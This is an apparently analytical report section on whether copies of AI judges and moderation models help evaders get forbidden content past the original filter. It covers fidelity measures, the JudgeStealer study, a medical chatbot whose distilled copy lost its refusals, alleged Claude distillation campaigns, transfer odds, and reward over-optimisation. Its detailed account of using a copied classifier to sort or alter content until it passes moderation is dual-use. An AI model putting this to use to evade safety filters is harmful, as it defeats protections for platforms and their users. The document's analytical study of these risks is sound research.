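$$0.1 \times \left(\ln\frac{0.04}{0.01} - \ln\frac{0.10}{0.20}\right) = 0.1 \times \ln 8 \approx 0.21.$$

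The reward model prefers A, even though the trained chatbot is still more likely to say B. Someone who looked only at the chatbot would conclude the opposite. The value of $\beta$ changes the size of the gap between the two rewards but not its sign, so a copier who only wants to know which answer is preferred doesn't need it.

The method requires the model's log-probability for every word fragment in complete responses that the copier supplies. Liang and colleagues note that commercial services typically do not expose their models' probabilities. Anyone can compute them for a model with open weights, but the copier also needs the exact reference model. Developers often release a base model and a finished chatbot, but the reference model is usually an intermediate version that they do not release.

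Finally, training must have come close to the optimum, and the formula's output does not show whether it did. Any chatbot that can produce the same responses as the reference model is optimal for *some* reward, and the formula returns that reward, whether or not the developer used it. Real training stops early and samples only a few of the possible responses, so the result is least reliable for responses that the chatbot rarely gave during training. For a safety-trained chatbot, those include many of the responses that break the policy.

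Even a perfect reconstruction returns only the total reward, not its separate parts. The Qwen team's final reward, for example, combined Qwen3Guard's verdict with a helpfulness score and a refusal penalty. A copier who wanted only the moderation verdict would first need copies of the other two parts in order to subtract them.

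## How faithful the copies made so far are

High overall agreement is weak evidence for premise 2, which concerns borderline content and content the original misses. Even a "copy" that never blocks anything agrees 95% of the time with a service that blocks 5% of messages. Experiments show that small models can imitate a large judge's preferences fairly well on general tasks, but there are hardly any measurements of how well they do so on the content that matters to an evader.

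### How to read an agreement figure

Statisticians correct for this problem with Cohen's kappa. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement that two models would reach if each kept its own blocking rate but chose at random which messages to block:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the copy that never blocks, $p_o = 0.95$ and $p_e = 0.05 \times 0 + 0.95 \times 1 = 0.95$, so kappa is 0.

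By contrast, a hypothetical copy that has learned something might block 500 out of 10,000 messages. The original also blocks 500, but the two have only 350 blocked messages in common.

| | Copy blocks | Copy allows |
|---|---|---|
| Original blocks | 350 | 150 |
| Original allows | 150 | 9,350 |

The two models agree on 97% of messages, compared with 95% for a copy that never blocks. Kappa shows the difference more clearly, at 0.68 compared with 0. An evader would care that the copy allows 30% of the messages that the original blocks, which neither measure gives directly. Fidelity reports should therefore give the figure for blocked messages separately.

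A test set drawn from ordinary traffic contains few blocked messages. A set of 1,000 messages would contain about 50, and a rate of 70% measured on those 50 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 900 blocked messages, or some 18,000 messages in all. Researchers can collect fewer messages by adding blocked content to the test set, as long as they still report results for blocked and allowed content separately.

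Studies should also report fidelity near the threshold separately. Suppose the original blocks everything that scores above 0.5, and the copy's scores are off by at most 0.1. The two models can disagree only on messages that the original scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Few ordinary messages fall in that range, so overall agreement stays high however badly the copy does there. Forbidden content that someone has altered just enough to pass is much more likely to fall in that range.

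Misses are the hardest to measure because, in the original's answers, a miss looks like any other allowed message until a person checks it against the policy. Overall fidelity is a poor guide to whether a copy repeats the original's misses, as the earlier example of copies A and B showed.

Scores on a scale need the same caution. If a judge gives 60% of responses a 7, 8 or 9 out of 10, a copy that always answers 8 is within one point of the judge 60% of the time.

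### Copies of general-purpose judges

The JudgeStealer study, which Sun and colleagues released in August 2026, has the most detailed fidelity figures for judges. The team copied four prompted judges and one reward model. Two of the judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are available only as services. The other two, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the reward model, UniRRM, have public weights. Most of the copies were very small models, either Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen3-1.7B, with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

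The prompts came from Alpaca and GPT4All, two public collections of general instructions. For each prompt, the team collected responses from three language models drawn at random from a pool of 25. The judges scored each response from 1 to 10 based on its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also compared responses in pairs and ranked them in threes, so the team could test the copies in all three formats.

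JudgeStealer collects only scores from the original. It favours material that is varied, that the half-trained copy scores with low confidence, or that exposes the copy's biases towards longer responses or towards a particular position in the list. It then converts the scores into comparisons and rankings and also trains the copy on those. Because a copy trained to rank tends to get worse at scoring, the last step is to retrain it on all three formats together. Without this step, the share of GPT-5.4's scores that the copy matched exactly on the Alpaca prompts fell from 38.3% to 27.3%.

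The conversion works because the judges are fairly consistent. On average, comparisons inferred from a judge's scores agreed with its direct comparisons 88.7% of the time. This suggests a rough limit for the method, since even a perfect copy of a judge's scores would reproduce only about 89% of its direct comparisons.

The following table gives the results for the Qwen3-1.7B copies on the GPT4All prompts, as percentages of the original's answers that the copy reproduced.

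| Original | Exact score | Score within one point | Comparison | Full ranking of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1 | 61.0 | 78.3 | 63.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0 | 67.0 | 81.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.3 | 64.0 | 85.8 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0 | 73.3 | 87.0 | 71.7 |

These figures measure fidelity, though Sun and colleagues call them accuracy. The paper's headline results are maxima of 73.3% for scores within one point, 87.0% for comparisons and 71.6% for rankings (the last truncated, not rounded). All three are for copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download instead of imitating. In these main experiments, where the judges gave their verdicts without written reasoning, the small JudgeStealer copies of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached at most 67.0%, 81.3% and 63.5% on the same measures. The weakest combination was a Llama-3.2-1B copy of GPT-5.4 on the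 Alpaca prompts, with 48.3%, 73.6% and 38.8%.

These copies had clearly learned a good deal. The judges could declare ties, so a comparison had three possible answers and a set of three responses had thirteen possible rankings. Random guessing would have matched about 33% of the comparisons and 8% of the rankings. The copies were less accurate at reproducing scores. Even the copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro was off by 1.3 points on average and by two points or more on 27% of responses. If a filter blocked everything below a fixed score, a copy with errors of that size would often be wrong about whether content near the cut-off would be blocked.

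The comparisons may also have been easier than those a moderation service faces. The models that wrote the responses ranged from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. The study's measures do not separate close pairs from easy ones or correct for chance.

#### How the budget and the copy's size affect fidelity

Sun and colleagues distinguish a low budget of about 300 queries from a normal one of about 2,000. The smallest budget in their test of different sizes was 0.5% of the available prompts, which for GPT-5.4 is roughly 90 prompts with three responses each, or 270 scores. With these, a copy came within one point of the judge's score about half the time and matched more than 70% of its comparisons. With 600 scores, the budget that the appendix gives for several GPT-5.4 experiments, the whole procedure took 66 minutes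 on a machine with NVIDIA H200 processors. Premise 1 therefore holds easily for general judging.

A copier can get a usable result without JudgeStealer's refinements. The team also trained copies on randomly chosen material, and on the Alpaca prompts the copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 made this way agreed with the original in 78.9% of comparisons, slightly more than the 76.2% for JudgeStealer's copy. JudgeStealer did better in most other settings, sometimes by a wide margin. For GPT-5.4 on the same prompts, its copy reached 77.1% agreement, compared with 56.3% for the copy trained on random material.

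Larger copies were more faithful. When the team replaced the copy of GPT-5.4 with one of 32 billion parameters, agreement on the GPT4All prompts rose as follows:

| Size of the copy | Score within one point | Comparison | Full ranking of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 60.1 | 77.2 | 60.6 |
| 4 billion | 64.3 | 87.4 | 71.5 |
| 32 billion | 74.2 | 86.2 | 80.4 |

A copier can do better than the headline maximums. On the Alpaca prompts, the 32-billion-parameter copy matched 90.7% of the judge's comparisons. But no copy of GPT-5.4, at any size, reproduced its exact scores more than half the time. Larger copies improved more at matching the judge's preference order than at matching its exact scores.

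Explanations had a similar effect. When GPT-5.4 wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, and the Qwen3-1.7B copy trained on that reasoning as well as the scores, their agreement on comparisons in the Alpaca test rose from 77.1% to 87.7%. Their agreement on exact scores did not improve. Part of the gain probably came from the judge rather than the copying method, because copies trained on random material improved even more, from 56.3% to 85.2%. A judge that reasons before answering may give more consistent verdicts, which are easier to imitate.

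#### Which answers the copier collects

In theory, comparisons reveal the order of a judge's scores but not their level. In one of the study's side experiments, the team used the whole budget of 600 queries on comparisons and trained a copy of GPT-5.4 on the results. On the Alpaca prompts, this copy matched 83.2% of comparisons, better than JudgeStealer's 77.1%. But it reproduced only 2.5% of the exact scores and came within one point on only 28.9%. The copy therefore looks excellent if measured only on comparisons, but it would predict poorly whether a response clears a fixed score.

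UniRRM, the reward model, was about as easy to copy as the prompted judges. It scores responses from 1 to 5, and the Qwen3-1.7B copy was off by 0.64 points on average. That copy agreed with UniRRM on 83.6% of comparisons and picked the same best response 79.7% of the time. The Llama copy did worse. It was off by 0.86 points on average, agreed on 76.6% of comparisons, and picked the same best response 70.0% of the time.

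Sun and colleagues list moderation among the uses of judges and warn that copying may weaken safety services. Their method lost little fidelity under the defences they tried, but they used only general instructions and asked the judges to rate the quality of responses, not to decide whether a policy allowed them. They also did not test known misses or attempts at evasion. Their experiments show that a small model can learn to score answers much as a large judge does from a few hundred scores. A safety policy might be easier to copy, because it has fewer possible verdicts, or harder, because its difficult cases are rarer.

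### Copies and harmful content

There is little evidence from systems closer to moderation. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, reported copying the guardrails of three commercial chatbots for under $85, with a match above 0.92. However, they measured the match on multiple-choice questions about values, not on blocking decisions, and did not test whether the copies help anyone evade the originals. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, applied the previous section's argument that a trained chatbot contains traces of its reward. They estimated a safety reward from a chatbot's responses, but judged the estimate mainly by how useful it was for undoing safety training, which does not show that it matches the developer's reward.

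*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) shows more clearly how a copy can differ from its original on harmful requests. Jahan and Sun sent 48,000 ordinary medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical chatbot. They used 25,000 of the answers to train a copy based on Llama 3, a general model with 8 billion parameters, at an estimated cost of $12. The training data contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

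They then gave 50 requests for harmful medical help to Meditron, the copy, and Llama 3 as it was before the training. Llama Guard, a moderation model, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Meditron gave unsafe answers to 66% of the requests, the original Llama 3 to 46% and the copy to 86%. On a set of 5,000 machine-written requests, the copy again gave the most unsafe answers, at 65.3%, compared with 48.9% for Meditron and 47.7% for the original Llama 3.

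Jahan and Sun report that the safety verdicts on Meditron and its copy agreed for 40 of the 50 requests. Together with the totals for each model, this fixes the number of requests in every cell of the table:

| | Copy's answer safe | Copy's answer unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron's answer safe | 7 | 10 |
| Meditron's answer unsafe | 0 | 33 |

The copy agrees with Meditron 80% of the time, but kappa is only 0.48, and the copy safely answered only 7 of the 17 requests that Meditron answered safely. By the same calculation, Llama 3 answered 14 of those 17 safely before the training. Training on Meditron's harmless answers therefore made Llama 3 less like Meditron on the requests that Meditron answered safely.

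The copy also gave an unsafe answer in all 33 cases where Meditron did. These cases can't show whether it learned anything about Meditron's particular weaknesses, because the copy is unsafe 86% of the time, and a model that answered every request unsafely would have matched Meditron in all 33 too.

The copy probably lost the refusals because its training data contained none, and the 25,000 examples of helpful answers trained it to comply instead. More data did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. A copy trained on 5,000 answers was unsafe on 76% of the requests, and one trained on 10,000 answers was unsafe on 86%.

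Several details weaken the study's broader claim that the copy kept Meditron's medical skill and lost only its safety. The study judges skill by how similar the models' texts are, not by whether their medical answers are correct. On BERTScore, a standard similarity measure, the copy scored 0.416 against Meditron, lower than the untrained Llama 3's 0.495. A second measure, the cosine similarity of whole answers, slightly favoured the copy, by 0.348 to 0.320. The paper's discussion gives the copy's BERTScore against Meditron as 0.541, but in the results that figure is for the similarity between the copy and its own base model.

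The safety labels are also hard to interpret. By Jahan and Sun's count, Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the harmful requests, yet Llama Guard labelled 66% of its answers unsafe. At least half of the replies must therefore have been counted as declining and also labelled unsafe. Some may have mixed a warning with harmful information, or Llama Guard may have reacted to the subject of the request. Llama Guard labelled only 17 of Meditron's answers safe, so the share of these that the copy preserved could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to two thirds.

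Despite these weaknesses, the experiment supports the limited conclusion that a copy's behaviour on ordinary inputs does not predict its behaviour on harmful ones. A moderation service helps the copier more than a chatbot does, because it returns a verdict on whatever it receives, and a "block" is as useful for training as an "allow". A copier who included enough forbidden content in the queries could therefore teach the copy to recognise it. With only ordinary traffic, the copier would be in the same position as Jahan and Sun's, and the copy might agree with the service almost all the time but recognise little of what it blocks.

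### Claude as a grader in reported distillation campaigns

The closest reported case outside the laboratory involves Claude, Anthropic's language model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic argued that models trained this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which fits the result of the medical study.

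Most of the alleged copying had nothing to do with judging, but DeepSeek's was an exception. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reproduces Anthropic's list of the targets of DeepSeek's operation, including rubric-based grading tasks that "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". The other targets listed were reasoning and writing answers to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy censors.

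The DeepSeek operation involved over 150,000 exchanges, or about 1% of the total. Interconnects considers this quite small for training a language model, but it is large for copying a judge. If one exchange in a hundred had been a grading task, that would make 1,500, more than twice the 600 scores that JudgeStealer needed to imitate GPT-5.4 moderately well. Anthropic's figure does not show how the exchanges were divided among the three purposes.

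Using Claude as a reward model is also different from copying it, because a developer can train another chatbot on Claude's grades without building a model that grades as Claude does. The accusation is therefore more relevant to premise 5 than to premise 2, since a model trained on Claude's grades might learn some of Claude's mistakes. However, a developer who had saved the grades could later use them to train a copy of the grader.

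The evidence for the campaigns comes mainly from Anthropic. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, the company based its attribution on IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases on reports from partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It also said it had traced metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the labs it accuses and takes part in policy debates. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently favoured export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI, and that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek a year earlier.

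In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a larger accusation, this time against operators linked to Alibaba. The Chinese newspaper Global Times responded the same week with *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In it, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the allegations an attempt to hold back China's technology and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. He objected more to Anthropic's motives and choice of words than to its description of the accounts and exchanges. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment when the article appeared.

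In September, Anthropic extended its accusations to seven companies, including Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short digest of a report in The Hacker News. The digest puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges and lists reasoning, coding, data analysis and tool use among the abilities the companies wanted to reproduce, but it does not mention grading. The number of exchanges indicates how much material someone could have collected, not whether any of the resulting models grades as Claude does, which could only be established by testing them against Claude.

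## Whether inputs that pass the copy also pass the original

Texts that fool a copy often fool the original too. In 2021 experiments on text classifiers, 28% to 77% of such texts did, depending on the models and the material. Nobody appears to have published the corresponding figure for a moderation service. The copy's overall fidelity is a poor substitute for that figure, because transfer depends on whether the copy repeats the original's mistakes.

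An evader can use a copy to sort existing content and keep whatever the copy allows, or alter content until the copy allows it. Either method counts as transfer if the content also passes the original. Sorting is easier to analyse because the analysis needs only four counts.

### From agreement to transfer

Suppose that 1,000 messages break the policy, and that the original blocks 950 of them and misses 50. A copy agrees with the original on 90% of its blocks and 90% of its misses. The copy therefore passes 45 of the 50 missed messages, but it also passes 95 messages that the original blocks. The share of the copy's passes that also pass the original is

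$$\frac{0.045}{0.045 + 0.095} = 32\%.$$

One in three forbidden messages that pass the copy also pass the original, more than six times the 5% success rate of forbidden messages submitted at random.

If the copy repeats only 20% of the original's misses and is otherwise unchanged, it passes 10 of the forbidden messages that the original misses and the same 95 that the original blocks. The share of forbidden messages passing the copy that also pass the original then falls to 10/105, or 9.5%. This removes most of the evader's advantage, but the copy's agreement with the original on forbidden messages drops only from 90% to 86.5%. The drop would be too small to notice on ordinary traffic.

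The general formula is simplest in odds. Write $m$ for the original's miss rate, $a$ for the share of its misses that the copy repeats, and $b$ for the share of its blocks that the copy wrongly passes. Among forbidden messages that pass the copy, the odds that one also passes the original are

$$\frac{m}{1-m} \times \frac{a}{b}.$$

The left-hand factor is the odds without a copy, here 1 to 19. The copy multiplies these odds by $a/b$, which is 9 in the first example and 2 in the second. Premise 3 is true whenever $a$ is greater than $b$. If a copy passes 10% of everything forbidden, whether or not the original passes it, then $a = b$ and the copy is useless for sorting.

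Because the odds depend on a ratio, a copy can also become more useful by making fewer mistakes of its own:

| Original's misses repeated | Transfer if the copy reproduces 90% of blocks | Transfer if it reproduces 99% of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 83% |
| 20% | 9.5% | 51% |

A copy that reproduced 99% of the original's blocks would be dangerous even if it led the evader to only 10 of the original's 50 misses. No copy of a judge described so far comes close to that precision. For copies that wrongly pass one blocked message in ten, how often the copy repeats the original's mistakes determines whether transfer is a serious or a slight problem. Anyone testing a copy should therefore report $a$ and $b$ separately.

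Jahan and Sun's experiment provides the counts needed to calculate how often the original shares a copy's failures, though the original was a medical chatbot, Meditron, rather than a filter. The copy answered 43 of 50 harmful requests unsafely. Meditron also answered 33 of those 43 unsafely (77%), compared with 66% of all 50, so the copy predicted Meditron's failures slightly better than picking requests at random. But the published totals imply that Llama 3, before any training on Meditron's answers, was unsafe on 23 requests and that Meditron was also unsafe on 20 of those (87%), so the untrained model predicted Meditron's failures at least as well as the copy did. With only 50 requests, the difference between 77% and 87% could easily be chance, and the training data contained no harmful requests. Still, the experiment gives no sign that copying helped to locate the original's weaknesses.

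### Why models share mistakes

The simplest reason for two models to make the same mistake is that they learned it from the same data. When the original misses forbidden content in one of the copier's queries, that query enters the copy's training set labelled as allowed. With a miss rate of 5%, 2,000 forbidden queries would produce about 100 such examples. The copy can learn the mistake if these examples share a pattern, such as harassment in one particular dialect. Scattered misses look like random labelling errors, which training tends to smooth out.

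A shared pretrained base is another reason the copy and the original make the same mistakes. Most moderation models start from a public language model, and a copier can start from the same one or a closely related one. If the base handles a dialect badly, both models may inherit the weakness before either is trained on moderation labels. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that reward models with the same pretraining make correlated errors.

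Models can also share mistakes because the same features of the text are useful to all of them. Insults are a good sign of harassment, so two developers working independently will probably both train models that rely on insults, and both models may miss harassment in polite language. To the extent that this explanation is right, an attacker could use an unrelated public model instead of a copy to find some of the inputs that pass the original.

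Any input that passes a perfect copy would also pass the original, because the two compute the same function. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) makes this point, and finds that changes to a network's internal representations usually do not transfer even between such networks. A moderation service accepts only inputs, so an evader would be using the kind of change that transfers. But real copies are imperfect, and the theory doesn't cover how fast transfer falls as a copy diverges from the original.

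### Why transfer fails

The most common obstacle is the copy's errors, the $b$ in the formula, where it allows content that the original blocks. Since the original blocks far more forbidden content than it misses, even a low error rate can produce more false leads than real ones. In the example above, a 10% error rate produced 95 false leads, while the copy found at most 50 real ones.

The service may also process content before the model receives it. An image service might shrink every picture to a fixed size. If the copy works on the full-sized picture, an alteration that depends on fine detail can change the copy's answer but be lost when the service shrinks the picture. The copier can learn some of this processing from the answers, but only if the queries happen to reveal it.

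Many platforms back up the moderation model with further checks, such as a second model, a review of the account's history or a human reviewer. If the copy was trained only on the moderation model's answers, an input that passes both the copy and the model must still pass these other checks. If they stop half of what the model misses, the 32% in the example would fall to 16%. A copy trained on the platform's final decisions imitates all the checks together, but if it sees only the text, it can't reproduce decisions that depended on who sent it.

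*Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which transfer also declined when the two models differed in data source, architecture or the balance between categories. Someone copying a commercial service doesn't know its data source or architecture and can only estimate its category balance.

### Transfer from copied text classifiers

The idea of copying a model to fool it is about a decade old. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of research on model stealing, credits it to Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. The review also notes that many later studies measured only transfer, meaning whether inputs that fool the copy also fool the original, and not how well the copy did the original's task. This makes it hard to tell from the literature how transfer is related to the copy's performance on the task.

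In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) copied text classifiers and tested whether inputs that fooled the copies also fooled the originals. The originals were based on BERT, an early pretrained language model. Two of them sorted reviews by sentiment, and two sorted news and blog posts by topic. The team trained each copy on the original's scores for other texts from a similar field, using as many queries as the original had training examples. At Google's prices, the queries would have cost between $7 and $520. The team then altered test texts until the copy misclassified them and counted how often the original misclassified them too.

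| Original's task | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Transfer with full use of the copy | Best of three other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 85.5 | 85.3 | 48.6 | 27.5 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6 | 94.1 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| News topics | 94.5 | 90.5 | 47.5 | 25.6 |
| Blog topics | 97.1 | 88.2 | 64.9 | 52.9 |

All figures are percentages. The three other methods did not use the copy's internal workings. With five times as many queries, transfer rose in three of the four tasks, to as much as 76.5% for blog topics, but stayed about the same for the Trustpilot reviews.

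The copies' accuracy was a poor predictor of transfer. The Trustpilot copy was almost exactly as accurate as its original and the blog copy was 9 points less accurate, yet transfer was much higher from the blog copy. That comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differ in other ways. Better evidence comes from the news task, where He and colleagues tried different pairings of models and matching the original's architecture mattered more than being slightly more accurate. When the original was based on the larger version of BERT, a copy of the same size reached 59.3% transfer and a smaller copy 42.7%, though their accuracy differed by about 1 point. When the original was based on the smaller BERT, the smaller copy reached 47.5% and the larger copy 37.2%, although the larger copy was slightly more accurate.

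Transfer was lower still when the original belonged to another family of models. It was 27.7% from a small BERT copy to an original based on the large version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Part of that drop may be because RoBERTa is harder to fool in general. Zhao and colleagues cite the experiments as proof that a copy shares the original's vulnerability to altered inputs. The pairings show that a copy shares some of that vulnerability, and that the amount depends heavily on which base model the copier chooses without seeing the original.

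Transfer also depended on the form of the originals' answers. When the originals returned only labels, the copies lost at most 2.6 points of accuracy, but transfer fell by 8 to 15 points. An operator who looked only at the copies' accuracy would have thought this measure nearly useless. Adding heavy noise to the scores reduced transfer to between 17% and 33%, but also reduced the originals' accuracy to between 62% and 88%, a greater loss than most services could accept.

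These experiments are limited evidence for premise 3. He and colleagues counted any misclassification as a success, but an attack on a moderation filter succeeds only if the filter allows something forbidden. They didn't test randomly altered texts for comparison, some of which would have fooled the originals simply because they were damaged. They also didn't try an unrelated classifier in place of the copy. The experiments therefore show that texts that fool a copy often fool the original too, but they can't show how much of that is due to the copying.

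### Separating the effect of copying

An experiment to isolate the effect of copying would have to compare a copy with an otherwise similar model trained without the original's answers. Studies of text classifiers published in 2025 and 2026 do not seem to include this comparison, but studies of other kinds of models include parts of it.

The closest evidence comes from language models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that training one model on another's outputs increased jailbreak transfer between them throughout training. This suggests that copying itself increases transfer, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for a filter, which returns a verdict rather than a whole text.

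A transfer rate can also be high because the original is weak. *AnchorRep* (2026) compares many language models and reports that two of them resisted at least 99% of the inputs that worked on any other model, while a third failed 60% to 82% of the time, whichever model the inputs came from. If the original were like the third model, a copy would appear highly effective, but so would almost any other model. A transfer rate without a comparison model is therefore weak evidence about premise 3.

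Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, show that two copies with similar fidelity can differ in transfer. They copied two kinds of small image classifier, an ordinary neural network and a spiking network, which turns each picture into random pulses and so may give different answers for the same picture. On simple pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, copies of both kinds agreed with their originals about equally often. On photographs, copying worked poorly for both. Agreement with the spiking network fell more than 2 points below agreement with the ordinary one in only 2 of 12 comparisons. Yet pictures altered to make the original choose a particular wrong category transferred to the spiking network 54% less often than to the ordinary one.

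The gap also appeared in a test on pictures of random noise, where agreement with the spiking network was 38% lower. Most of the difference came from randomness in the spiking network's answers. When the copier asked about each picture five times and kept the most frequent answer, transfer on the handwritten digits rose to the same level as for the ordinary network. The same may hold for prompted judges, whose answers also vary.

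A study of watermarks gives the clearest evidence that copies can miss rare behaviour. Some owners train a model to give secret, odd answers to a few unusual inputs so that they can recognise a stolen version. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) tested whether copies learn these answers, using a lightweight type of classifier and ordinary neural networks. Copies trained on the models' labels agreed with them closely on normal data, but on the secret inputs they matched the planted answers no more often than chance, for all four datasets and every type of model. The copier's queries had contained nothing like the secret inputs, so the copies had no opportunity to learn the answers.

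An original's isolated misses resemble planted answers in that they are wrong, rare and unlike most of what the copier sends. If the copier's queries do not reach them, the copy will probably not repeat them. The comparison is weaker for misses that come from a shared base model or from features that every classifier relies on, because the copy can acquire those without querying them. In the earlier formula, $a$ should therefore be low for misses peculiar to the original and higher for misses that many models share. This means that the misses most likely to transfer from a copy are also the ones an evader could find with some other model.

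### Why a harder search on the copy can backfire

An evader can go beyond sorting content or altering it until the copy allows it, and search for content that the copy scores as very safe. This may not leave a margin for the copy's errors, because the search selects for content that the copy scores as safer than the original would, as well as content that the original would also score as safe.

Researchers who train chatbots call this problem over-optimisation or reward hacking. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, so a chatbot trained too hard against it produces responses that score well but that people don't like. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000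 pairs of responses, then trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they searched for responses that a proxy scored highly and scored those responses with the gold model.

The gold model is thus the original, and each proxy is a copy of it. Gao and colleagues worried that their results might not carry over to human judges, because two reward models may resemble each other more than either resembles a person. That concern doesn't apply to copies of a moderation service, because the original and the copy are both models.

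The team searched by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far a search had gone, they used the KL divergence between the language model's output before and after, and wrote $d$ for its square root. The gold model's score, counted from the starting level, followed two formulas:

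$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the initial gain from searching and $\beta$ is the damage from searching too far. In both formulas the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

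With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain from best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = 2$. Since the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, this corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. The whole gain would be lost only when choosing among 24 million, so simple selection backfires slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to searches of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

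#### Two kinds of error

If the copy's score is the original's score plus random noise, a harder search is wasteful but not harmful. Gao and colleagues give the formula for this case. When both scores average zero and the noise is normally distributed, content with a copy score of $s$ has an expected original score of

$$s \times \frac{\text{variance of the original's scores}}{\text{variance of the original's scores} + \text{variance of the noise}}.$$

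If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of the original's scores, the original's score will on average be 0.8 times the copy's. Content that the copy scores at 5 would average 4 from the original, and content it scores at 10 would average 8. The gap widens as the evader raises the copy's score, but the original's average score keeps rising too.

The gold scores in the experiments fell, so such noise cannot have been the only cause. Gao and colleagues suspect that the search reaches responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned from ordinary responses that longer is better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where the gold model stops. A copy of a moderation model has the same weakness if the search leads to content unlike anything in the copier's queries.

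The effect of a copy's errors can also depend on whether they involve common or rare outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyses a model small enough to calculate exactly, whose true reward starts at 0.31. When the proxy overrated outputs that were initially rare, optimisation raised the true reward to 0.67 before it fell to 0.40. When the proxy overrated an output that was already common, the true reward fell from the beginning. A copy that wrongly allows a common type of forbidden content might therefore mislead an evader even in a brief search.

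*Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that a proxy's accuracy among the highest-scoring responses determines the outcome, and that errors about the worst responses do little harm. For an evader, the corresponding responses are the forbidden content that the copy scores as safest, and the copy's average fidelity indicates little about its accuracy there.

#### How much more labels help

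With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' proxies did little better than chance, whatever their size. Above that, more labels led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Using four times as many labels helped considerably, but training four times on the same labels didn't help. Sun and colleagues, starting from newer base models, later needed only 600 scores to imitate GPT-5.4 moderately well, so the threshold isn't universal.

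Using a larger language model to write the responses neither worsened nor delayed over-optimisation. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion. If the same is true of filters, a more capable text generator will not make up for a poor copy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of labels. In their simplified model, the gold scores of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the gain can't exceed

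$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm makes additional labels steadily less valuable. If every response is relevant, the limit set by the labels is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. Five hundred times as many labels raise it by little more than a third.

The team tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, growth with the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80% for growth with the square root of $M$. Plain $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern also held with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's strict preference.

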